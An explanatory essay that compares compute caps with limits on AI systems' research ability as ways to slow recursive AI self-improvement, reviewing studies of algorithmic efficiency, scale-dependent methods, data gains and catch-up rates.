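# Compute caps and research-ability limits as ways to slow recursive AI improvement

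## What is being limited: computing power or the ability to do AI research

In recursive AI improvement, AI systems carry out research that leads to more capable AI systems, which then carry out more or better research. The mathematician I. J. Good sketched the idea in 1965. He reasoned that a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual task could also outdo people at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. For about fifty years this was mostly a subject for theorists. By 2026 the companies with the largest models were using them in their own research, and people inside and outside the companies were proposing ways to slow the process, largely because they feared that systems improving in this way would become hard to monitor and control.

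Most of the proposals limit computing power, how much AI research AI systems may do, or both. AI development uses very large amounts of computing power. The two limits act on different parts of the same process, so gains in other parts may offset a limit on one.

### How a developer makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its developer produces it in a final training run, using many chips to adjust the numerical parameters of a neural network. The network is trained first on a very large body of text and other data (pre-training), then on narrower material and practice tasks that prepare it for use (post-training). A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it.

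Before the final run, which produces the released model, the developer tests ideas in trial runs of various sizes, often called "derisking runs", according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI. Experimental compute is the computing used for these trial runs. The developer also generates artificial training data and trains some models that it never releases.

Final training runs account for a small share of what AI companies spend on computing for research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclosed the totals. These figures are rough. About 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated training cost rests on a guess about a single model, and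 excluding that model's family lowers the company's share to about 12 percent. The rest of the spending covers data generation and other work as well as trial runs. The shares also measure dollars rather than FLOP. Chips sit idle more during experiments, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

Inference compute is the computing used to run a trained model. Much of it serves customers, but a growing part runs models that do research for the developer, writing code, launching trial runs and interpreting the results. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch announcement for a family of models, reports that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, but doesn't state the share itself.

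### The improvement loop

Algorithmic efficiency links these three uses of computing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so that a method which reaches the old level with half the FLOP doubles efficiency. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading. Anson Ho, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for Epoch AI, argues that much of the measured gain probably comes from better training data. Training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute:

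effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If efficiency triples, a run of 10^26 FLOP has the effective compute that a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP had before.

The loop begins with a model that works as a researcher, alone or with people. It proposes a change to the training method and tests it in trial runs, which takes both inference and experimental compute. A successful change raises algorithmic efficiency, but models become more capable only when the developer uses the new method in a training run. The resulting model is a better researcher, so it takes over its predecessor's work and finds the next improvement sooner, or finds one its predecessor would have missed. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the main delay in each cycle at about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model; post-training alone is much quicker.

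Cunningham and colleagues describe each link in the loop by an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a one percent change in an input. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop. Suppose, for illustration, that one percent more algorithmic efficiency made models two percent more capable, and that one percent more capability sped up the discovery of improvements by 0.3 percent. Then each one percent gain in efficiency would speed up discovery by 0.6 percent. Because the elasticities multiply, a limit that lowers any one of them weakens the whole loop, and a limit that reduced one to zero would break it. Separately, each improvement may directly make the next one easier or harder to find.

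AI can also speed up AI research without a new training run. In a separate post on efficiency, OpenAI credits its model GPT‑5.6 Sol with autonomously making several improvements to the software that runs its models and agents. Such gains let the same chips run more copies of a model, including copies that do research. Cunningham and colleagues treat inference efficiency as a second stock of knowledge, alongside training efficiency.

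Forethought also describes two slower loops, one in which AI systems design better chips and a later one in which AI systems and robots build more chips. New chip designs take many months to reach production and new factories take years to build, so proposals to slow recursive improvement in the near term mostly concern the software loop.

### The forms of each limit

"Limiting compute" can mean several measures, and so can "limiting AI research".

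| Measure | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | The FLOP of any single training run | Any number of runs below the maximum; all inference |
| Cap on a developer's hardware | The chips that one developer may own or rent | How the developer divides those chips among training, experiments and inference |
| Cap on computing for capabilities research | The share of a developer's computing that goes into making models more capable | Service to customers; safety research |
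| Compute freeze | Growth in all the computing available for AI, whatever its use | Any use of the existing stock |
| Research-ability limit | How much AI research a model may be able to do, or how much people may use it to do | Research by people |
| Research restriction | The development of new training methods, whether people or AI systems do the work | Training with methods already known |

OpenAI's GPT‑5 shows how a compute cap can differ from a cap on a developer's hardware. GPT‑5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT‑4.5, but Epoch AI thinks its development probably took more compute in total, including experiments, because OpenAI's spending on R&D computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The amount counted under a compute cap would have fallen, while the amount counted under a hardware cap might well have risen. A compute cap restricts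 experiments only if a single run would exceed the cap.

A worldwide compute freeze is broader than a cap on one developer's hardware, but it is looser in that a leading developer could still grow by buying or renting chips that now do other work. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing probably does not go to frontier AI. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing or other outside inputs, so whether it would occur is a question about what happens under a compute freeze. Under a compute cap, developers could keep adding chips for experiments and automated researchers, so an answer that assumes constant computing may not apply.

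Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose the third measure in the table, with a ceiling of 15 percent. Companies would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and submit the totals to an independent auditor. Their category of capabilities work includes training runs, experiments, data generation and the inference that supports them, so this one ceiling covers all three uses of computing in the improvement loop. Classifying the jobs would be hard, and Larsen and Dean concede that they have no crisp definition of capabilities work and that there are many edge cases.

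A research-ability limit can restrict either what a model is able to do or how its developer uses it. The first kind would bar a developer from training or deploying a model that passes some test of research skill. The second would allow a model that is a strong researcher but bar the developer from using it to work on its successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, offers an example of each. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. Under his proposal, a qualified agency would set the thresholds, and regulators would block models that exceeded them without matching gains in safety. He named no values. Such a threshold is a research-ability limit only if the capability it covers is AI research.

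His example of a limit on use is a waiting period during which developers could not use a much more capable new model to advance later frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Häggström (2026) quotes the exact wording in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and attacks the wait as absurdly short. The rule covers each model that advances the frontier and bars its use in research on the capabilities of future models. Anthropic can still use older models for that research during the wait. If training takes three months, which is Forethought's figure, a 14-day wait would lengthen each turn of the loop by at most roughly 15 percent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by about 67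 to 100 percent.

People disagree about how much research by AI systems is too much. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, supports laws against letting AI systems control the development of their successors without practical human oversight. It objects to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, since the field has long worked that way.

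Under either version of a research-ability limit, human researchers continue to raise algorithmic efficiency as fast as they can, whereas a research restriction would stop them too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines limits on training FLOP with a legal ban on research that advances toward superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) goes further than a waiting period and calls for a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, with an international agreement to follow. Neither proposal requires distinguishing an automated researcher's contribution from a person's.

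### The case for compute caps

Supporters of compute caps rely on three premises.

1. Research results raise capability only through training compute.
2. Finding the results also takes computing.
3. Inspectors can verify computing more easily than they can verify research ability.

The premise about training compute has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that a new method has no effect until a training run uses it. Apart from gains in inference, this is close to true by definition, but it gives little support to a compute cap, which permits every run below the maximum. The strong reading is that the important methods help mainly in very large runs. An improvement that saves a larger share of computing in large runs than in small ones is called a scale-dependent gain, and Ho thinks a handful of these probably account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. If future discoveries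 are of the same kind, a developer that is not allowed to enlarge its runs will benefit little from them, however many its automated researchers find.

The premise about finding results concerns experimental compute. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT‑4.5, as saying that many software ideas look good in small runs but fail in large ones. Other ideas work only in larger models. Training on human feedback, for example, would probably have been wasted effort on a model as small as GPT‑2 but became important at the size of GPT‑4. If researchers can learn what works only by trying it at scale, a shortage of computing slows the search. This premise supports a cap on a developer's hardware, or a compute freeze, more than it supports a compute cap, which would slow the search only if the decisive experiments were larger than the legal maximum.

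The practical argument for limiting computing power is that it is easier to verify. Training runs use physical chips, which inspectors can track, so Scher and colleagues rely on tracking chips and checking their use to limit training. To limit research, they have to fall back on legal prohibitions and a mix of verification methods.

### The case against relying on them

The opposing case also has three premises.

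4. Efficiency gains lower the computing that a given capability needs.
5. Many past gains were cheap to find.
6. Reasoning may replace experiments.

If a law caps runs at F FLOP, and algorithmic efficiency at the scale of the permitted runs grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years the largest legal run has an effective compute of F × gᵗ, in units of the starting year. If g were 3, for example, the largest legal run would have nine times the original effective compute after two years. Strong automated researchers would presumably raise g, making the cap become less effective sooner. A supporter of caps can answer that g would fall once runs stopped growing, because developers would no longer benefit from scale-dependent gains. Cunningham and colleagues report the counterargument that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs, and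 that under a lasting constraint they might look for methods that suit small ones.

If past gains took little compute to find, experimental compute was never as scarce as supporters of caps suppose, and a cap on it would have to be very tight to matter. Under almost any cap, researchers could still have made discoveries that needed only small trial runs.

The claim about reasoning concerns how readily it can replace experiments, which economists would measure by the elasticity of substitution between the two. If the elasticity is below one, the scarcer input limits output, so researchers in a laboratory with a million automated researchers and few chips for experiments would mostly be waiting for chips. If it is above one, extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, perhaps because better researchers choose their experiments more carefully or predict the results without running them.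 Automated researchers still need inference compute for that thinking, so under a compute freeze a laboratory would have to choose between running experiments and running more copies of its researchers.

Someone who accepts all three premises will want to restrict the researchers, through a research-ability limit or a research restriction. This argument does not refute the premise about verification. An opponent of compute caps who grants that premise still has to explain how inspectors would measure research ability or detect banned research.

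## Whether better algorithms help without more training compute

If the strong reading of the first premise is right, new methods should do little for a developer whose training compute stays fixed, and this can be tested.

### Two formulas for capability

Models of AI progress usually equate capability with effective compute. With A for algorithmic efficiency and T for training compute, that gives:

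C = A × T

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency (A) directly. They estimate its growth by taking the growth in capability, subtracting what growth in training compute (T) would explain, and crediting the rest to better methods. Economists estimate productivity growth in much the same way, as the output growth that labour and capital leave unexplained. In making these estimates, AI researchers assume that a better method multiplies the value of compute by the same factor in small and large training runs.

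In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues put the opposite assumption in an extreme form:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, so better methods raise capability only while A is below T. Once A reaches T, the developer's training runs are too small to exploit further improvements in methods, and capability stays at T² until compute grows.

Suppose that T stays at 100 while automated researchers raise A from 50 to 10,000. Under the first formula, capability rises 200-fold, from 5,000 to 1,000,000. Under the second, it only doubles, from 5,000 to 10,000, because improving methods beyond A = 100 has no effect.

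The unused methods would still exist, however. If the developer then doubled T to 200, capability would double to 2,000,000 under the first formula but quadruple to 40,000 under the second, because the extra compute would also make better methods usable. So if the second formula were right, a cap would hold back progress very effectively, but it would also build up a stock of methods that developers could use as soon as they broke the cap or a government lifted it.

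Cunningham and colleagues present the second formula as a limiting case, not a description of real training. Only experiments can show how close real methods come to it.

### Retraining old architectures

The most direct test is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier study had estimated that pre-training efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To look for the source of that rise, Gundlach and colleagues rebuilt older designs and trained them on the same text as a modern one. They measured the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs C FLOP to reach a certain loss (the model's error in predicting text outside its training data) and a new method needs only C / f(C), the gain is f(C). A gain that is the same at every C fits the first formula, and one that grows with C is scale-dependent.

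The modern design was a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. In a version with 3.6 million parameters, Gundlach and colleagues replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative one. A newer activation function cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and a newer optimizer by 1.67. The largest saving, a factor of 1.87, came from better placement of the normalization steps, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Learning-rate schedules made almost no difference.

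Even these modest savings overlap. Four changes distinguish the modern design from a 2017-style Transformer, and multiplying their separate estimates gives 3.55. But reverting all four together increased the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Replacing parts one by one therefore exaggerates what each part contributed.

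They then trained three families of models in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters: the modern Transformer, the 2017-style Transformer and the LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time. In each family the loss, less an irreducible floor, fell as a power of compute:

loss − floor = a × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.089 for the older one, so the two improve with compute at nearly the same pace and the modern one's compute advantage stays roughly constant. The LSTM's exponent was 0.067, so the gap between LSTM and Transformer widens with compute, from 7.9-fold at the loss a Transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP to 29-fold at the lowest loss compared. These exponents imply that every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the gap by about 2.4.

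Gundlach and colleagues identify one other gain that depends on scale, which they calculated rather than measured. It comes from changing how compute is divided between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. The scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 led to models that were too large for their training data, and the "Chinchilla" study corrected this in 2022. The correction makes little difference in small training runs, but its effect grows with the size of the run.

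Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute frontier in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers improves efficiency by a factor of 352 and the rebalancing by 3.7. All other changes contribute a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The switch and the rebalancing, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88 percent of that total on a logarithmic scale. In very small runs the total is only about 76, even with generous allowances for better data and better tokenizers (the programs that cut text into units), which the larger total leaves out. Over eleven years, these totals equal gains of about 2.1 times a year in large runs and 1.5 times in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same work for gains of 2.5 times a year at frontier scale and 1.5 at small scale.

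How much this supports compute caps depends largely on where the cap is. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates imply that a developer limited to runs of 10^16 FLOP throughout the decade would have gained perhaps 20-fold from better algorithms, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's law over ten years. With a cap of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have gained the full 3,360-fold without enlarging its runs, provided that somebody still discovered the methods. Most of that gain would have come in one jump, when the Transformer appeared. After that, the same figures imply roughly a tenfold gain in six years, or about 1.5 times a year.

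The results don't support the second formula, in which new methods eventually stop helping at a fixed T. The Transformer beat the LSTM in every comparison, and it is more valuable when the budget is large, even if that budget is fixed. A compute cap would stop the growth in measured efficiency that comes from larger budgets without any new discovery. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this growth with a single design, a Transformer with one later addition, trained on ever larger budgets. Compared with LSTMs, its efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year, and this growth would fall to zero under a cap. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, it stays twice as efficient every year.

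Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the influence of algorithms that help more at larger scale as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress will be ineffective unless compute is also limited. A developer barred from inventing new algorithms could still get more out of the Transformer by doing larger training runs.

Cunningham and colleagues write that the experiments show "conclusively" that C = A × T is wrong. That seems fair for the change from LSTMs to Transformers, where the difference in slope is clear, but the size of the effect at frontier scale is very uncertain. The essay on software progress for Epoch AI criticized an earlier version of the paper for extrapolating over five orders of magnitude of compute, and the revised version still extrapolates about as far. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either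 direction changes the 2023 total from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860, and making the same change less carefully gives a range of 17 to 2.16 million. The scale-dependent changes have the largest share in every version. But 72 percent of the total, again on a logarithmic scale, comes from one comparison with an architecture that few people have tried to scale, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that a better-tuned LSTM might do better.

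### Methods that work in small models

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked whether language models would keep improving if hardware stopped improving. They divided methods into compute-independent ones, which give similar savings at low and high compute, and compute-dependent ones, which give large benefits at high compute but little benefit, or even harm, at low compute.

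Layer normalization, introduced in 2016, is one of their compute-independent methods. Signals inside a neural network can become very large or very small during training, which slows learning. Earlier networks corrected this with averages over a whole batch of examples, but this was unreliable for text because batches vary. Layer normalization instead uses the mean and variance within each example. In the original tests, an LSTM with layer normalization needed about 60 percent of the usual training steps, a 1.67-fold gain. The method does not require a large model, and developers still use it or close variants.

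The paper's example of the other class is multi-query attention, from 2019. In a Transformer, the network compares each word's "query" with the "keys" of earlier words to determine how much of each earlier word's "value" to take in. It does this many times in parallel units called heads, and each head normally has its own keys and values. The model has to keep all of these in memory while generating text. Multi-query attention lets the heads share one set, which shrinks the stored data by a factor equal to the number of heads. In the original tests, translation quality and training speed hardly changed, but generating a word became about twelve times faster. This mattered little in the small models of 2019 but became important once models were large and their inputs long.

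To test the classes, Sanderson and colleagues used a program called nanoGPT to train small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Every run lasted 50,000 steps. They counted the steps each modified model needed to match the unmodified model's final loss, so a gain of 2 means half the steps. Besides the two methods above, they tried rotary embeddings (the newer encoding of word order), FlashAttention, which does the same arithmetic but moves less data around the chip, and sparse attention, in which the model relates each word to only some of the earlier ones.

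| Method | Class | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | Compute-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

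Sanderson and colleagues conclude that progress could continue under a complete hardware freeze, and they report a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. That gain was in the smaller of their two models. It was only 1.8-fold in the other, which was about twice as large, and this is odd for methods that are supposed to help regardless of compute. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The runs were also short, about a twelfth of full training, so part of the gain may be faster early learning rather than a better final model.

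The evidence for the compute-dependent class is weaker still. Neither method scored better than the unmodified model at either size, so the tests show a shrinking disadvantage but no large benefit. Some of the scores are also hard to reconcile with the losses. At the larger size, sparse attention had a lower final loss than the unmodified model (3.418 against 3.542), which should give a gain above one under the stated definition.

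The case for that class therefore rests mostly on published results for large models. From these, Sanderson and colleagues estimate 20- to 50-fold gains for the Transformer and 7- to 11-fold gains for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and send each word through only a few of them. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), a commentary by one of the team, suggests that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain to date. That share depends on how the gains are counted, because gains that multiply don't divide neatly into percentages. But the ranking agrees with Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the largest gains came from methods that do best at scale, while the methods that work at any scale were worth less than a factor of two each.

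The label "compute-dependent" can be misleading when assessing a compute cap, because it covers two kinds of methods. Some save training compute only in large runs. Others, such as multi-query attention, save almost no training compute at any size but are valuable because they make large models more efficient to run. A compute cap does nothing about the second kind. A developer could use multi-query attention in the largest legal model and run more automated researchers on the same chips.

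### DeepSeek-V3 and scarce chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model while export controls limited its access to high-end chips. The training took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800 chips, according to Sanderson and colleagues. Llama 3.1 405B, which they rate as comparable or worse, took 30.84 million GPU hours, about eleven times as many, on more powerful H100s. They attribute V3's efficiency to a mixture-of-experts design, a form of attention that needs less memory, and mixed-precision training, which does part of the arithmetic with numbers stored in fewer bits.

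An opponent of compute caps can point out that V3 matched a much larger run. If regulators had concluded from Llama 3.1 that this capability required 30 million chip-hours, and had capped training runs slightly below that, V3 would have been well under the cap. The case also fits the counterargument about lasting constraints that Cunningham and colleagues report. They note that academic laboratories already look, to some extent, for methods suited to small runs.

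Supporters of compute caps can answer by citing Josephson, who notes that the methods that mattered most to V3 were compute-dependent. DeepSeek had fewer chips than its American rivals but enough to train a 671-billion-parameter model, and the same methods would have helped less in a far smaller run. The company's chief executive also said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". His complaint is evidence that hardware limits hurt. It is weaker evidence about a compute cap, since the export controls limited the chips DeepSeek could obtain but set no maximum for a single run.

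The factor of eleven is weak evidence for either side. It compares chip-hours, not FLOP, and mixed precision mainly reduces the chip time each operation takes, which would not help a developer under a law that counts operations. The two companies also used different training data, and some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. Sanderson and colleagues use this ratio as their upper estimate of the gain from mixture-of-experts, though they note the confounding factors. Gundlach and colleagues interpret the literature on that design as supporting a gain of at most 2. If they are right, most of the difference between V3 and Llama came from something other than mixture-of-experts.

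### Training data

The experiments on architectures all hold the training data fixed, so they miss any gains from better data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that these gains make up most algorithmic progress, although he sees signs that architectures and optimizers have recently begun to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared the effect of changing the model design from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with the effect of changes in open datasets over roughly the same years. The early dataset held about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages linked on Reddit. By 2025 the open datasets drew on the whole web, and developers filtered them with classifiers trained to predict which pages would improve a model. On what Patel and Han call a naive interpretation of their result, most progress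 between 2019 and 2024 came from data.

If so, the slopes of Transformers and LSTMs are a poor guide to what a cap would do, because better data might help in runs of any size. There is some direct evidence of large gains at constant compute. The essay for Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model trained with the same amount of compute, which scores substantially higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The essay also reports that capabilities rose in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, more likely because of better data than because of scale-dependent methods.

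Some gains from data are less useful under a compute cap than they look. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. But someone had to train the teacher first, so comparisons that count only the small model's FLOP overstate the saving. According to the Epoch AI essay, if the largest run so far is 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets developers reach that level of capability with less compute, but not exceed it. It would spread existing capabilities to smaller developers without advancing the frontier.

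Other improvements, such as filtering, don't depend on a larger model in this way, but researchers have not established whether their benefits depend on scale. Loss is a poor measure of this because it depends on the text used to measure it. Gundlach and colleagues cite one large comparison, at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, in which most older web datasets came within a factor of three of one another, although the comparison's creators claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering pre-training data gives a one-time boost, whereas developers can keep producing data for post-training, perhaps with AI systems producing much of it.

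### Post-training

The premise is hardest to judge for post-training. The Epoch AI essay lists estimated gains of 5- to 30-fold from single post-training innovations. For the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, it lists a gain of roughly tenfold on science and mathematics tests. Gundlach and colleagues point out that reasoning models need much more inference compute, so part of the compute burden shifts from training to inference. Because a compute cap doesn't count inference, developers under a cap would find that shift attractive.

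There are two reasons to expect scale to matter somewhat even here. First, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Millidge attributes reinforcement learning's recent progress partly to base models becoming good enough to earn some reward from the start. Second, the Epoch AI essay cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curve, much as the Transformer did.

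The first of these reasons gives little support to a cap near today's frontier. A base model that is too weak for reinforcement learning prevents the gain, but developers passed that point some time ago, and a cap at current sizes would still allow base models that are strong enough. If better algorithms also steepen the curve, larger post-training runs would bring larger gains, and a cap that counts post-training FLOP would limit those gains. Nobody outside the companies can say how much that matters because, as Cunningham and colleagues report, scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished. Josephson, whose team left post-training out, expects it to behave quite differently from pre-training because it often uses smaller models and many experiments.

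The strong reading of the premise, that the important methods help mainly in very large runs, is therefore about half right for pre-training and unproven for the rest. A cap would end the efficiency gains that developers get just by enlarging their runs. It would not stop them from using better architectures, datasets or practice tasks at the largest legal size. If that size is near today's frontier, even a scale-dependent method could bring large gains, and the cap's effect would then depend mostly on how often researchers find such improvements.

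## How quickly efficiency gains erode a fixed compute cap

How long a compute cap delays a given capability depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Published estimates imply growth of about 1.5-fold to 60-fold a year. A strict cap would last fifteen years at the lowest rate but only eighteen months at the highest.

### What a yearly rate measures

Some researchers express gains in algorithmic efficiency as a yearly factor. Others use a halving time, which is how long it takes for the compute needed for a fixed capability to fall by half. A 3-fold yearly gain corresponds to a halving time of about seven and a half months.

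The Epoch AI essay on software progress describes two ways to estimate its rate. The simpler one is to pick a level of capability, list the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them, and draw a line through them. This requires few assumptions, but it often leaves only a handful of data points. The other is to use data from many models to fit an equation relating capability, compute and release date. This uses more of the data, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the equation. With either method, researchers often have to guess how much compute a company used.

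The estimates also measure somewhat different things. Some cover only pre-training, while others include at least part of post-training. Some track the leading developers, while others track how quickly anyone can match a level already reached. Nearly all come from years when the largest training runs were growing fast.

### The main estimates

The slowest estimates of efficiency gains come from early or small models. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply a gain of about 1.5-fold a year for small language models.

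For years the standard estimate of annual efficiency gains in language models was about 3-fold. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed the error rates of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. The paper started from a scaling law, in which error falls as models and datasets grow, and added a term that lets each parameter and each word of training text count for more every year. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given error rate halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3). That is a 2.7-fold gain a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3, for pre-training alone.

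This study is also the source of the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain. Ho and colleagues got that number by extrapolating their rate over nine years, and they never saw a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. They warn that their results are not compelling evidence that anyone could train an extremely small model to match a much larger one, which is what a developer under a strict cap would try to do. Their equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one date. According to the Epoch AI essay, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

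Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated a similar rate, 3.5-fold, but measured capability by time horizon instead. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, they compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in each family share training methods and differ mainly in compute.

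The broadest dataset gives a higher and less certain figure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then assumed that

C = k × ln(T) + b

where C is capability, T is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the yearly gain is e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6-fold.

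Almost everything depends on k, which the paper estimates from three families of Llama models with four models in each. The Llama 2 family alone gives about 4-fold a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. Other methods in the same paper give 3.5-fold, 10-fold and 20-fold. The lowest has a known bias because it estimates k from models of different dates, and so attributes some of the effect of better methods to compute.

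In the February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who also led both of the studies above, gives a best guess of about 10-fold a year for efficiency gains across all training, including post-training, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. He says the guess might change from one day to the next. One reason he gives to doubt it is that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a 10-fold rate implies a million-fold gain between two models whose designs are not very different. His comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b gives only 2- to 5-fold a year.

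### First arrival and catch-up

The highest estimates measure catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls after somebody first reaches it. Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty that limits training runs, measured this for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of a series of scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks, he drew a trend line through the models that had set a new low for the compute needed. Compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and nearly 60-fold on an average that gave more weight to the lines he trusted. The individual lines ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. His own overall estimate, which the Epoch AI essay also lists, is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

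One critic objected that a few inefficient models drove this result, chiefly Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for weak methods. If an inefficient model is the first to reach a performance level, the next competent model to reach it will appear to show an enormous gain, even if its methods are not new. Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to reach one of the levels, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less estimated compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also describes Grok 3 and Grok 4 as probably inefficient for their size. In an extreme case from Ho and colleagues' 2025 data, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models would give a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold,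 a year.

Scher replied by rerunning the analysis without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16. The critic conceded that these two models were not the main cause, but still distrusted a method whose results changed so much with choices that should hardly matter. Their final forecasts for the following year were similar, at about 13-fold and 20-fold.

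Catching up is easier than getting there first because a follower knows the goal can be reached and can often work out how the leader did it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of them, DeepSeek-R1, took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1.

Followers can also distil the leader's models. Epoch AI guesses that this cuts the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks, but would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each word and scored 71.5 percent on a test of graduate-level science. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs scored 62.1 percent, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 33.8 percent, not far above guessing.

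Which rate applies to a compute cap depends on what the government wants to prevent. If larger models already exist when the cap takes effect, and developers are still allowed to use their outputs, small legal models could approach the larger models' abilities at roughly the catch-up rate. If the government wants to keep everyone below a level that no model has reached, developers have no model to copy, so the slower rates for first arrival are a better guide.

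### How long a cap lasts

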